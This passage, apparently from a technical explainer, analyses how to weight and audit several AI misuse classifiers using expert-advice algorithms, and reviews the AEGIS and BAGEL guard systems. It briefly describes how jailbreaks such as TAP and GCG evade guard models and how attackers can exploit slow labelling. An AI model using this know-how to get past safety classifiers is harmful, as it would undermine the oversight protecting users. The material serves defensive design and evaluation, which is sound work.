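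An infinite learning rate gives *follow the leader*, which always uses the expert with the fewest mistakes so far. If it breaks ties at random, it makes 7,500 expected mistakes on the alternating sequence, while the best expert makes 5,000. It can do very well when one classifier is clearly best and nobody is manipulating the requests. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that follow the leader's regret may then stay constant, while the worst-case bound for Hedge grows with $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can improve on that growth rate in the worst case.

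If the developer knows neither $k$ nor $T$, there are three common options:

- **Doubling:** Apply the doubling trick to a guess at $T$ instead of $k$, again resetting the weights each time.
- **A decreasing rate:** Make $\eta$ in round $t$ proportional to $\sqrt{\ln N/t}$. This keeps the weights and gives a regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every $T$ at once.
- **A rate set from the data:** AdaHedge, the algorithm in *Adaptive Hedge* (2011), adds up the mixability gap as it runs and lowers the rate once the sum has used up a budget. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{k^*\ln N}$, where $k^*$ is the best expert's actual number of mistakes.

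AdaHedge suits misuse classifiers best of the three, because a good classifier misjudges only a small fraction of the traffic. But a developer with a few thousand labelled requests can estimate $k$ well enough to use Freund and Schapire's formula, which is simpler to run and check.

### Expected mistakes and a single run

The 230 mistakes are an average over the learner's random draws, but a system runs only once, and an unlucky run can exceed the average. In each round, the difference between the outcome (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) and the probability of a mistake, $q_t$, averages zero given everything that came before, even if an attacker chose the request after seeing the earlier draws. The sum of these differences is rarely large, so the number of mistakes in a run rarely far exceeds the sum of the $q_t$.

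Azuma's inequality, which Filmus and colleagues use elsewhere in their proofs, makes this precise. In the form for differences that span an interval of length 1, the actual number of mistakes exceeds the sum of the $q_t$ by more than $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\varepsilon)/2}$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 10,000 requests, that allows 152 extra mistakes, which is a loose limit because it ignores how small most of the error probabilities must be if they add up to only 230. Freedman's inequality takes this into account. Writing $\mu$ for the bound on expected mistakes, it gives

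$$M \le \mu + \sqrt{2\mu\ln(1/\varepsilon)} + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, provided the best expert makes at most $k$ mistakes. In the running example, the learner makes at most 279 mistakes with probability 99%, and the chance of more than 320 is below one in a million. Even a very unlucky run therefore stays well below the 403 mistakes that an opponent can force on a deterministic rule.

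This reassurance applies only to the total. If experts holding 10% of the weight wrongly pass a particular harmful request, that request has a 10% chance of getting through, however low the total is over the other 9,999.

### The best possible randomised guarantee

In 1996, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a randomised learner could guarantee half the mistakes of binomial weights, their deterministic algorithm, plus at most a constant. Filmus and colleagues answered in 2023 that it cannot in general, and found how large the extra term has to be. If $D$ is the binomial-weights bound, the optimal randomised bound is

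$$\frac{D}{2} + O\bigl(\sqrt{D}\bigr),$$

where $O(\sqrt{D})$ stands for a term no larger than a constant multiple of $\sqrt{D}$. With two experts, the extra term really does grow at that rate. For two experts and $k = 200$, half of $D$ is 200.5, while their exact formula,

$$k + \left(k+\tfrac12\right)\binom{2k}{k}\Big/4^k,$$

gives an optimum of about 208.

They also state the optimum as $k + \Theta(\sqrt{k\log N} + \log N)$, where $\Theta$ means that the unavoidable regret lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. Hedge already has regret of this order, so a better algorithm can improve only the constants.

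For the running example, $D$ is 424 and half of it is 212, but the theorem gives no value for the constant in the extra term. An opponent can make eight experts behave like two by having them copy each other, so the two-expert formula implies that no randomised rule can guarantee fewer than about 208 expected mistakes. A large volume of harmless traffic doesn't weaken the opponent. Filmus and colleagues show that the opponent needs only slightly more than two rounds per expected mistake, so fewer than a tenth of the 10,000 requests could be enough to force that many.

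### The randomised Littlestone dimension

Filmus and colleagues derive these results from a quantity they call the *randomised Littlestone dimension*, which describes the opponent's best strategy as a tree. Each branching point is a request, and its two branches are the possible labels, misuse and harmless. A path from the top to an end point is one possible sequence of labelled requests. The opponent may use only trees in which every path leaves at least one expert with at most $k$ mistakes.

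The opponent starts at the top of the tree and tosses a fair coin to choose each label. Whatever probability of blocking the learner uses, it errs with probability one half, so its expected number of mistakes is half the average path length. The randomised Littlestone dimension is half the largest average path length of any permitted tree. Filmus and colleagues prove that it equals the optimal bound by describing a learner whose expected mistakes never exceed it. Against a deterministic learner, which errs at every step, the bound depends on the shortest path instead.

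Suppose one of three classifiers (a guard model, a probe and a text filter) never errs ($k = 0$). On the first request, the guard model votes to block and the other two vote to answer. If the label is misuse, only the guard model can be the perfect expert, and the game ends. If the label is harmless, the guard model is ruled out, and the opponent sends a second request on which the probe votes to block and the filter votes to answer.

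| Labels on the path | Perfect expert | Probability | Length | Optimal learner's expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| misuse | guard model | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| harmless, misuse | probe | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 |
| harmless, harmless | text filter | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 |

The average path length is 1.5, so the opponent can force 0.75 expected mistakes. No other tree for three experts forces more, because with $k = 0$ each path needs its own perfect expert. The optimal learner blocks the first request with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2. It then makes 0.75 expected mistakes on every path, so the opponent cannot force more by choosing labels some other way than by coin flip.

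### Why following one drawn expert is not optimal

Hedge, with equal weights on the three classifiers, would block the first request with probability 1/3. If the label is harmless, its expected number of mistakes is 1/3 on the first request and 1/2 on the second, for a total of 5/6, which is more than 3/4. Unequal weights don't help, because the opponent can make the expert with the largest probability the one that is wrong. That probability is at least 1/3 in the first round and at least 1/2 in the second.

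The learner does worse because it fixes its probabilities before it sees how the experts split. When two experts vote against one, a label that proves the single expert right eliminates the other two and ends the game. A learner that sees the split first can therefore accept a higher chance of error when the single expert is right in exchange for a lower chance when the pair is right. Filmus and colleagues prove that learners restricted to following a distribution over experts are suboptimal even when one expert is perfect. This is consistent with Freund and Schapire's proof that the constants in Hedge's bound are the best possible, because their proof concerns the general problem of dividing a stake among options, where the learner has no verdicts to see.

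A learner that does look at the verdicts can choose its probability of blocking, $p$, as a function of the share $q$ of the weight that votes to block. With $c = 1/\bigl(2\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}\bigr)$, it can use any $p$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$$1 + c\ln\bigl(1-(1-\beta)(1-q)\bigr) \;\le\; p \;\le\; -c\ln\bigl(1-(1-\beta)q\bigr).$$

The right-hand limit keeps the expected loss on a harmless request to at most $c$ times the fall in the logarithm of the total weight. The left-hand limit does the same for a harmful request. A suitable $p$ always exists, and adding up the rounds gives

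$$E[M] \le \frac{k\ln(1/\beta)+\ln N}{2\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

This bound is exactly half the deterministic weighted-majority bound for the same $\beta$. In the running example it is 221, compared with 230 for following a randomly drawn expert and a minimum of 208 for any randomised rule. Filmus and colleagues credit *How to Use Expert Advice* with a slightly simpler bound, $k + \frac{1}{2}\log_2 N + \sqrt{k\ln N}$, which gives 222.

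If the experts on one side hold no more than $(1-\beta)/4$ of the weight, or one-eighth when $\beta = 1/2$, the rule also lets the learner follow the other side with certainty. A system that instead follows one expert, drawn at random in proportion to weight, would follow a classifier with 5% of the weight against all the others on about one in twenty of the requests where it disagrees with them.

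The fully optimal algorithm is harder to use. It requires the randomised Littlestone dimension for every combination of mistakes the experts have left, and a direct table for eight experts and $k = 200$ would need about 80 trillion entries. It also requires $k$ in advance. Filmus and colleagues remove that requirement by running the optimal algorithms for all values of $k$ as experts inside another expert-advice algorithm, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{M^*\log M^*}$ to the optimal bound $M^*$. The added complexity is hard to justify for a gain of at most 13 or 14 mistakes over the rule above.

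### Choosing between a vote and a draw

A deterministic vote is repeatable, so engineers can reproduce a reported error, and the developer can tell a user which classifiers caused a refusal. With a random draw, two people who ask the same harmless question may get different results. Logging the random numbers makes each decision reproducible, but the explanation for a refusal may still be chance.

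A vote can also be more accurate than any of its members, which the worst-case bounds don't show. If three equally weighted classifiers each err independently on 2% of requests, a majority vote errs on about 12 requests in 10,000, while following one classifier at random errs on an expected 200. Real misuse classifiers tend to fail on the same requests, so the vote's advantage will be smaller, but a developer should measure it on old labelled requests before switching to random selection for a better worst-case bound.

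A random draw helps more when attackers can find requests that split the classifiers and can predict which side will win. It is a poor choice where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, since someone whose request has a 10% chance of passing can submit it again. For other categories of misuse, the rule that uses the verdicts is a reasonable compromise. With $\beta = 1/2$, it decides deterministically whenever at least seven-eighths of the weight agrees and randomises only the remaining decisions, and it still guarantees at most 245 expected mistakes in the running example.

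## Pricing the two kinds of error and obtaining labels

The bounds so far count a miss and a false refusal as one mistake each, so in the running example a rule that never blocks makes 100 mistakes, while the best classifier makes 200.

The developer can assign a separate loss to each kind of error. For example, a loss of 50 for a miss and 1 for a false refusal means accepting up to 50 false refusals to prevent one miss.

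| Rule | Misses | False refusals | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10 | 190 | 200 | 690 |
| Classifier B | 20 | 180 | 200 | 1,180 |
| Never block | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Always block | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

A rough estimate of how many false refusals one miss counts as is often enough. Classifier A has a lower total loss than never blocking if a miss counts as more than about 2.1 false refusals, and a lower total loss than always blocking if it counts as fewer than 971. The choice between two good classifiers is more sensitive to the estimate. A classifier with 5 misses and 500 false refusals has a higher total loss than A when a miss counts as 50 false refusals, but a lower one when it counts as more than 62. A developer who counts a miss as 1,000 false refusals, which might be reasonable for help with a nerve agent, should refuse every request in that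 category or find a better classifier, because reweighting these classifiers cannot make answering worthwhile.

### Choosing a bound for priced errors

Hedge requires losses between 0 and 1, so the developer divides every loss by 50. A miss then has a loss of 1, a false refusal has a loss of 0.02, and classifier A's total loss is 13.8. With $\beta = 0.6$, a miss multiplies a classifier's weight by 0.6 and a false refusal multiplies it by $0.6^{0.02}$, or about 0.99, so 50 false refusals reduce the weight as much as one miss.

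With A as the best of the eight classifiers, the bound based on the number of rounds is

$$50\left(13.8 + \sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \ln 8}{2}}\right) \approx 5{,}790.$$

This is more than the 5,000 that never blocking costs, so a combination could meet the guarantee without catching a single harmful request.

The bound based on the best expert's loss uses the same formula as for mistakes, with 13.8 in place of $k$:

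$$50 \cdot \frac{13.8\ln(1/\beta) + \ln 8}{1-\beta}.$$

Its smallest value is about 1,140, near $\beta = 0.6$. An expected cost of 1,140 allows fewer than 23 misses on average, so the combination catches at least 77 of the 100 harmful requests on average.

The two bounds differ so much because the rounds-only analysis assumes that the loss on any request could be as high as 1, which gives a mixability gap of up to $\eta/8$ per request. The loss on a harmless request is at most 0.02, so Hoeffding's lemma limits the gap there to $\eta \times 0.02^2/8$, which is 2,500 times smaller. Repeating the calculation with the correct range for each request gives a bound of about 1,210. This requires an estimate of how many harmful requests will arrive, a number attackers control, so the loss-based bound is usually easier to apply.

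The choice of bound also changes how the system behaves. The rounds-only analysis gives $\beta = 0.96$, at which a classifier loses only 4% of its weight for missing a harmful request. At that setting, even the loss-based formula guarantees no better than about 3,300. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar advantage in problems with many labels, where bounds based on the best expert's errors improve on bounds based on rounds if that expert rarely errs. For misuse detection, a developer can check any proposed bound by comparing it with the total loss from never blocking and from always blocking. If the bound exceeds either, the developer could get a stronger guarantee without classifiers.

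Prices can differ between categories, but the largest price sets the unit of loss for the whole system. If one category has a price of 1,000, classifier A's cost of 690 becomes a loss of 0.69, and the best guarantee rises from 1,140 to about 3,980, even if no request in that category arrives. Keeping a separate set of weights for that category avoids this increase.

With a deterministic vote, the developer can also favour one kind of error by lowering the share of the weight needed to block below one half. With $\beta = 0.6$ and a threshold of one half, each miss removes at least 20% of the total weight, and the usual argument allows at most 40 misses. With a threshold of 10%, a miss requires experts with more than 90% of the weight to be wrong, so it removes at least 36% of the total, and the limit falls to 20 misses. The limit on false refusals rises from about 1,790 to about 8,980, which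 is nearly all of the harmless traffic. The prices already affect the weights, so a lower threshold in effect counts the price of a miss twice.

### When only blocked requests get a label

All these bounds require a correct label after every decision, but many review processes cover only flagged requests. If reviewers see only the requests that the system blocks, they can find false refusals but not the misuse it allowed.

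Suppose the guard model holds most of the weight and passes a new kind of jailbreak, while the probe flags it. The system answers and nobody reviews the request, so neither weight changes. The same thing happens on every later attempt. The probe gets no credit for these correct flags, but it still loses weight whenever it wrongly flags a request that the system blocks.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named this problem *apple tasting*, after a person who must taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate their main result for a sequence that some expert labels perfectly. If a deterministic learner with full labels makes at most $M_+$ false positives and $M_-$ false negatives, a randomised learner that sees labels only after predicting "1" makes at most

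$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

expected mistakes. Here "1" means block, so $M_+$ counts false refusals and $M_-$ counts misses. Only the misses carry a factor that grows with traffic.

With one perfect classifier among eight, the halving algorithm makes at most 3 mistakes, which could all be misses or all be false refusals. The formula then gives a bound of about 349 for 10,000 requests. A more cautious rule does much better by blocking whenever any remaining classifier votes to block, and dropping each classifier that proves wrong. The perfect classifier is never dropped, so the rule has no misses. Each false refusal removes at least one of the other seven classifiers, so the rule makes at most 7 mistakes, however many requests arrive.

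The same idea works with imperfect classifiers. Suppose the developer drops a classifier only after its 191st false refusal. Classifier A makes only 190, so it stays in the pool, and any harmful request that gets through is also one of A's 10 misses. Each false refusal by the system is also a false refusal by at least one classifier still in the pool, so the system makes at most $7 \times 191 + 190 = 1{,}527$ false refusals. The total loss is therefore at most $10 \times 50 + 1{,}527 = 2{,}027$, and the developer needs no labels for answered requests. However, the developer must guess the limit of 190 in advance, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of classifiers rather than its logarithm.

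Large pools are harder because there are too many experts to rule out one by one. In one example, 100 kinds of request are each sent 100 times in a row, and there are 101 experts. One expert regards everything as harmless, and each of the others regards exactly one kind as misuse. If the learner blocks a kind at least once, the opponent makes that kind harmless, so the learner has made a false refusal. If the learner never blocks a kind, the opponent makes it misuse, so the learner has missed it 100 times without seeing a label. The learner therefore makes either a false refusal on every kind or 100 misses on one kind. Both give at least 100 mistakes, the square root of the number of requests $T$, although one expert is perfect. Raman and colleagues use blocks of repeated requests in a similar way to prove that randomised learners' mistakes also grow at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

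*Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the corresponding result when the best expert makes up to $k$ mistakes. If the number of experts $N$ is between $T$ and $2T$, the best deterministic mistake bound is of order $\sqrt{T(k+\log N)}$. An opponent can thus force on the order of $\sqrt{Tk}$ mistakes, or about 1,400 before constant factors when $k = 200$ and $T = 10{,}000$.

Randomisation lets the learner add $k$ to the square-root term instead of multiplying the two inside it. Raman and colleagues prove a bound of

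$$k + 3\sqrt{T\ln N}$$

for their algorithm EXP4.AT, or about 633 mistakes with eight classifiers. The algorithm follows a weighted draw but also blocks every request with a small minimum probability $\eta$, even if all the experts vote to answer. When a label arrives, it divides the loss by the probability of having blocked that request. A label that had a 1% chance of appearing counts a hundredfold, so the estimated losses are correct on average.

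In the running example, the recommended $\eta$ is about 0.01, so if the classifiers passed almost everything, random blocking would cause close to 100 false refusals. The bound also weights both errors equally, and the 633 mistakes it allows are more than six times as many as a policy of never blocking would make. A developer that is allowed to store and read answered requests should not accept this arrangement, because reviewers can label requests that were answered. Apple tasting describes the problem better where privacy commitments rule out reading answered requests.

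*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner chooses which item from a finite set to judge next. This fits a backlog of recorded requests better than live traffic, because a team can work through a backlog in any order.

### Random audits

An audit sends a request to a reviewer whether or not the system blocked it. The theory of obtaining only some of the labels is called *label-efficient prediction*. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) established matching upper and lower bounds for this problem.

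Suppose a team can review about 500 of the 10,000 requests. After each decision, the system selects the request for audit with probability $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For an audited request, it divides each expert's loss by 0.05 before updating the weights, and for the others it changes nothing. Each audited error thus stands for 20 errors. The rounds-only bound on regret becomes

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8\varepsilon},$$

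and the best $\eta$ gives

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}},$$

where $m = \varepsilon T$ is the expected number of audits. For 500 audits this is about 456 extra mistakes, compared with 102 for full labels. Auditing one request in twenty therefore multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, cite a worst-case lower bound with the same growth in $T$ and $m$, so a better algorithm could improve only the constant and minor terms.

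For $k = 200$, the loss-based analysis again gives a tighter upper bound on total mistakes than the rounds-only analysis, about 358 compared with 656. With prices of 50 and 1, however, the guaranteed maximum cost is about 3,980 with 500 random audits, compared with 1,140 with full labels. Reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless requests, because only about five of the 500 audited requests are harmful. On average, the audits reveal 0.5 misses out of classifier A's ten.

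A better use of that time is to review the requests on which the classifiers disagree. If all eight give the same verdict, the label multiplies every weight by the same factor and the probabilities for the next request don't change. If the classifiers disagree on 600 of the 10,000 requests, labelling those 600 produces the same decisions as labelling all 10,000, so the guarantee is again 1,140.

If even the disagreements are too many to review, Castro and colleagues make the audit probability depend on how divided the weight is. With a share $x$ of the weight voting to block, they audit with probability

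$$\min\left(4x(1-x) + \frac{\eta}{3},\ 1\right).$$

At $\eta = 0.041$, the scheme audits every request on which the experts' weight splits evenly, about 20% of those where 5% of the weight dissents, and 1.4% of those where none does. It provably keeps the same worst-case regret bound as labeling every request, which is 102 mistakes in the running example. The learner must divide each audited loss by that request's audit probability. Otherwise, contested requests would count too heavily in the weight updates because they are audited more often.

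They also prove that if one expert is consistently better than the rest by a margin $\Delta$ in expected loss, the number of labels grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is of little use for misuse classifiers with low error rates. If the best one errs on 2% of requests and the next on 3%, then $\Delta = 0.01$ and the expression comes to a million labels for 10,000 requests. Any saving would depend on the classifiers agreeing on most traffic, which a developer can check directly.

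Some random audits of unanimous verdicts are still necessary, although they don't reduce regret. Only these audits can find a harmful request that every classifier passed. Reweighting can't fix such a miss, so a developer who finds one should retrain a classifier or add another.

Reviewers can also rule on a request before the system answers it, which both supplies a label and prevents an error. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) analyses queries that reveal the best action in advance, in a setting where the learner sees losses only when it makes a query. With $m$ queries, regret is at most

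$$2\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}},\ \frac{T^2\ln N}{m^2}\right\}.$$

With 2,000 queries, this gives a bound of about 104 mistakes, compared with 228 for 2,000 ordinary audits. With 500, ordinary audits have the better bound, 456 compared with about 1,660. Holding requests for review also makes users wait, so it suits a narrow category where misses are serious better than general traffic.

### Labels that arrive late

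A reviewer may need hours or days to label a request, and the system makes many decisions in the meantime. Suppose each label arrives after the next 99 requests. One crude solution is to run 100 copies of Hedge in rotation, with the first copy handling requests 1, 101, 201 and so on. The label for a copy's last request then arrives before its next one. Each copy handles 100 requests with a regret of at most about 10.2, so the total regret is at most about 1,020, ten times the bound for immediate labels.

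Keeping a single set of weights and updating it as labels come in will usually work better. In the worst case, though, regret grows with the square root of the delay under any method. An opponent can send each request 100 times in a row, so that 10,000 requests give the learner only 100 distinct ones to learn from, each counting 100 times. Attackers have reason to do something similar, since a jailbreak that works is worth reusing until somebody notices. Thirty copies sent before the first label arrives cost 1,500 at the prices above, more than twice classifier A's cost for all 10,000 requests.

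Late labels can arrive in any order without changing the final weights in Hedge, because an expert's weight depends only on its total loss. This fails if the weights have a floor or the system drops experts. For each request, the system must store the audit probability and each classifier's original verdict. Rerunning an updated classifier on an old request could count errors the original version didn't make or miss errors it did.

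Delay can also bias the weights if the two kinds of error surface at different speeds. A user who gets a false refusal can complain within minutes, while a miss may surface only in a later investigation. Strict classifiers then lose weight for their false refusals before lenient ones lose weight for their misses. Treating unreviewed requests as harmless makes this bias permanent. It is safer to leave them unlabelled and apply each day's labels together, once the reviewers have finished that day's sample.

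### Honest mistakes by the judge

Whoever supplies the labels, a person or a model, will get some wrong. If the two errors have equal prices and the judge mislabels a share $\nu$ of requests at random, a classifier with true error rate $e$ appears to have the rate

$$\nu + (1-2\nu)e.$$

With $\nu = 5\%$, classifiers that err on 2% and 3% of requests appear to err on 6.8% and 7.7%. The order stays the same and the gap is only slightly smaller, so the learner can still find the better classifier, though it needs a little more time.

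This reassurance no longer holds when misuse is rare and the two kinds of error carry unequal penalties. A judge that mislabels 5% of each class marks 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests as misuse, along with 95 of the 100 harmful ones, so 84% of its "misuse" labels are wrong. For each "misuse" label, the learner gives a penalty of 50 to every classifier that passed the request. The table shows the average penalties the learner would record with one such judge, and with a second, independent judge who must confirm each "misuse" label.

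| Rule | True cost | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 690 | 24,935 | 1,863 |
| Never block | 5,000 | 29,500 | 5,750 |
| Always block | 9,900 | 9,410 | 9,885 |

With labels from only one judge, blocking everything appears to have by far the lowest loss, and a learner with that rule in its pool would soon refuse nearly all requests. Having a second judge confirm the 590 "misuse" labels restores the correct ranking of the rules. The second judge must be independent of the first, since two copies of the same model would tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

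A developer that knows the judge's error rates can also correct the charges. Let $a$ be the share of harmless requests that the judge marks as misuse and $b$ the share of harmful requests that it marks as harmless. A classifier that passes a request is charged $50(1-a)/(1-a-b)$ if the judge marks it as misuse and credited $50a/(1-a-b)$ if the judge marks it as harmless. A matching correction applies to classifiers that block. If both rates are 5%, the charge is 52.8 and the credit is 2.8. Over many requests, the judge's errors cancel out. The correction is sensitive to errors in the estimate of $a$. If the developer estimates it at 4% when it is really 5%, the correction overcharges classifier A by about 5,300 across the harmless requests it passes.

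Judges also make systematic errors. A judge built on the same language model as one of the guard models will probably mark as harmless some of the harmful requests that the guard model misses, and record false refusals against the classifiers that caught them. The guard model then gains weight because it resembles the judge. Careful human reviewers can also disagree about borderline requests, because they can read the same rule on laboratory chemistry differently. Having two people label a sample separately shows how often this happens, and frequent disagreement usually means that the written rules need revising before the weights are adjusted.

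### Signs that labelling is failing

The developer can detect labeling errors by tracking the losses of two constant rules, "always block" and "never block", on the random audits without giving either rule a vote. In 500 audits with correct labels, always blocking should have a loss of about 495, never blocking about 250, and classifier A about 35. If always blocking comes to have the lowest loss, the judge is probably marking too many harmless requests as misuse. If never blocking has almost no loss while attacks are known to be under way, the reviews are missing the harmful requests.

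Planting requests with known labels gives a direct measure of the judge's error rate. If 200 of the planted requests are harmless, a judge with a 5% error rate should mark about ten of them as misuse, and a judge with a 1% error rate about two. The planted requests should resemble real traffic, including borderline cases, because any judge can recognise obvious examples.

A classifier with a recorded error rate close to zero is suspicious, particularly if it is related to the judge. A sudden shift in the weights just after the developer changes the judge or its instructions is also suspicious. A growing labeling backlog is another warning sign, because the weights then reflect increasingly old attacks. So is a difference in age between the labels for blocked requests and those for answered requests.

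Finding no misuse in an audit is weak evidence that a classifier misses little. Classifier A answers 9,720 requests, including its 10 misses, and a random sample of 500 of them has about a 59% chance of containing none of the 10. If all 500 are harmless, the 95% upper limit on the share of misuse among answered requests is about 0.6%, or nearly 60 misses.

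## Published systems that reweight or retrain guard models

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, is an early application of Hedge to guard models. The researchers trained three guard models and used Hedge's weights to choose which one to follow. Several later systems instead learn their weights before deployment or retrain the classifiers when new attacks appear.

### Hedge over three guard models

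Two of the AEGIS experts are versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model with 7 billion parameters. The third is a version of NeMo43B, a general-purpose model with 43 billion. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned all three on 11,000 exchanges labelled by people, who marked some as "Needs Caution" because they were ambiguous. The "defensive" Llama Guard learned to treat those exchanges as unsafe, and the "permissive" one as safe.

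Which model performs best among NeMo43B and the defensive and permissive versions of Llama Guard depends on the data. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On the AEGIS test set, NeMo43B had an F1 of 0.89, the defensive Llama Guard 0.85 and the permissive one 0.76. On a dataset of 1,680 prompts from OpenAI's moderation team, the permissive model scored highest at 0.77, followed by NeMo43B at 0.71 and the defensive model at 0.68.

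For the online test, the team fed the OpenAI prompts to the system one at a time and used GPT-4 to label them. The learner ran Hedge with a learning rate of 0.05, so each error multiplied an expert's weight by about 0.95.

The printed algorithm computes the loss by applying an unspecified function to the label minus the verdict, and it allows losses from −1 to 1. If the function kept the sign, a false refusal would receive a loss of −1 and raise the expert's weight. A reimplementation can avoid this by taking the absolute value.

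GPT-4 was also a questionable judge for these experts. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts about critical risks, GPT-4 scored 89%, while the three experts scored between 97% and 100%. If GPT-4 made the same errors as a judge, the expert that scored 100% would lose weight on 11 prompts it had classified correctly. Ghosh and colleagues treat a language model as a stand-in for a human compliance team, which they expect to supply the labels in practice.

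The proposed system alternates between two phases because people cannot label every request. In a short adaptation phase, all the experts run and every request gets a label, until the regret levels off. The expert that did best then moderates alone for a much longer compliance phase, while staff monitor its performance. This saves computing as well as labels, but Hedge's guarantee covers only the labelled rounds. An attacker who finds a weakness in the chosen model can exploit it until the next adaptation phase. Random audits spread the same number of labels over all the traffic and keep a regret bound for every request, but all the experts must run on each audited request.

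### Is the regret bound informative?

Ghosh and colleagues list three experts and a dataset of 1,680 prompts but do not state how many of either the online run used. Assuming it used all of them, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the rounds-only bound on regret is

$$\frac{\ln 3}{0.05} + \frac{0.05 \times 1{,}680}{8} \approx 32 \text{ errors}.$$

The best possible learning rate, about 0.07, would lower this only to 30.

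Whether 32 is small depends on how much the experts' error counts differ. A classifier that catches $C$ harmful prompts and makes $E$ errors has an F1 of $2C/(2C+E)$. If, for illustration, each expert catches 400 harmful prompts, their F1 scores correspond to about 239 errors for the permissive Llama Guard, 327 for NeMo43B and 376 for the defensive Llama Guard. Picking one of the three at random and following it throughout would make about 75 more errors on average than following the best, so a guarantee of 32 is useful but modest.

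The bound is also close to the loss Hedge would incur. Hedge's expected loss is never smaller than its mix loss, so with these error counts it would make at least 22 more errors than the permissive model, whatever the order of the errors. If the errors were spread evenly, the permissive model would need about 930 labelled prompts to reach 90% of the weight. That is a long adaptation phase for a team that labels by hand, and a developer with that many labelled prompts could instead use them to compare the three models directly.

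The jailbreak tests covered each model separately. One attack, TAP, uses a language model to write and refine jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning reduced TAP's success rate from 67% to 33% against Llama Guard and from 89% to 0% against NeMo43B. The other attack, GCG, appends a string of characters optimised to make a model comply. It never succeeded, but the team had optimised the strings against other models.

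Ghosh and colleagues did not test the combination against attacks, leaving that to future work. By their own figures, learning from ordinary traffic could make the system easier to attack. On the OpenAI prompts, the weights should move towards the permissive Llama Guard. If both Llama Guard versions fail against TAP equally often, the attack would succeed 22% of the time with equal weights and 33% of the time once the permissive model held all the weight.

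### The "perturbed" update

The paper also tests a variant that is supposed to add random noise to the weights, so that the learner can switch experts faster and attackers cannot tell which one it will use. The printed update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\, e^{-\eta \ell_t} + e^{-e^{-1/\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.26.$$

The added term is the cumulative probability of the Gumbel distribution at $1/\eta$, which at this setting is about 0.98 for every expert in every round. The printed formula therefore adds a constant, not a random value, though the code may have done something else.

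The constant stops the weights from separating. Each error multiplies a weight by 0.77, which removes 23% of it, and each round adds 0.98. For an expert that errs on a share $e$ of requests, the average gain and loss balance when

$$0.98 = 0.23\, e\, w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \approx \frac{4.3}{e}.$$

If two classifiers err on 2% and 3% of requests, their weights settle around 214 and 143, and the learner keeps following the worse one about 40% of the time. However long it runs, the learner errs on 2.4% of requests, which is about 40 more errors than the better classifier makes in 10,000 requests and 400 more in 100,000. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to traffic, which Hedge is designed to prevent.

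In return, the learner reacts quickly. If the better classifier makes two errors in a row, its weight falls from 214 to about 129, below its rival's. This fits the finding that the perturbed version does better when the worse expert becomes the better one. Methods designed to track a changing best expert can adapt this way with a guarantee.

The constant does not hide the choice of expert, because anyone who knows the labels can compute the weights. The only randomness comes from drawing the expert, which plain Hedge already does. Real Gumbel noise would not have helped either, because adding a fresh draw of it to the logarithm of each weight and following the expert with the highest total selects each expert with exactly the same probability as Hedge.

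### Combinations that don't learn from their errors

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, a system built from nine small classifiers. Each is a copy of Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned on a different dataset of attacks. For each prompt, BAGEL picks five of the nine at random, averages their scores and compares the average with a threshold. An optional router, a small language model, predicts which classifier suits the prompt and ensures that the selection includes it.

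The test set came from five datasets that no member had trained on. The last column below applies the measured error rates to the running example, again counting a miss as 50 times as bad as a false refusal.

| System | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 | Cost in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, 5 random members | 34.2% | 30.7% | 0.757 | 4,750 |
| BAGEL, router and 2 random members | 32.5% | 28.8% | 0.772 | 4,480 |
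| StruQ | 6.5% | 73.2% | 0.880 | 7,570 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 43.1% | 6.8% | 0.717 | 2,830 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 52.8% | 8.9% | 0.631 | 3,520 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0.886 | 9,900 |

Flagging everything has the highest F1 because about 80% of the test prompts are malicious. In the running example, where 1% of prompts are malicious, BAGEL's loss is only slightly below the 5,000 from never blocking, and ShieldGemma does clearly better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BAGEL because, as Hassan and colleagues point out, at least 19% of the harmless test prompts imitate jailbreaks, and a developer could raise the thresholds to reduce false refusals.

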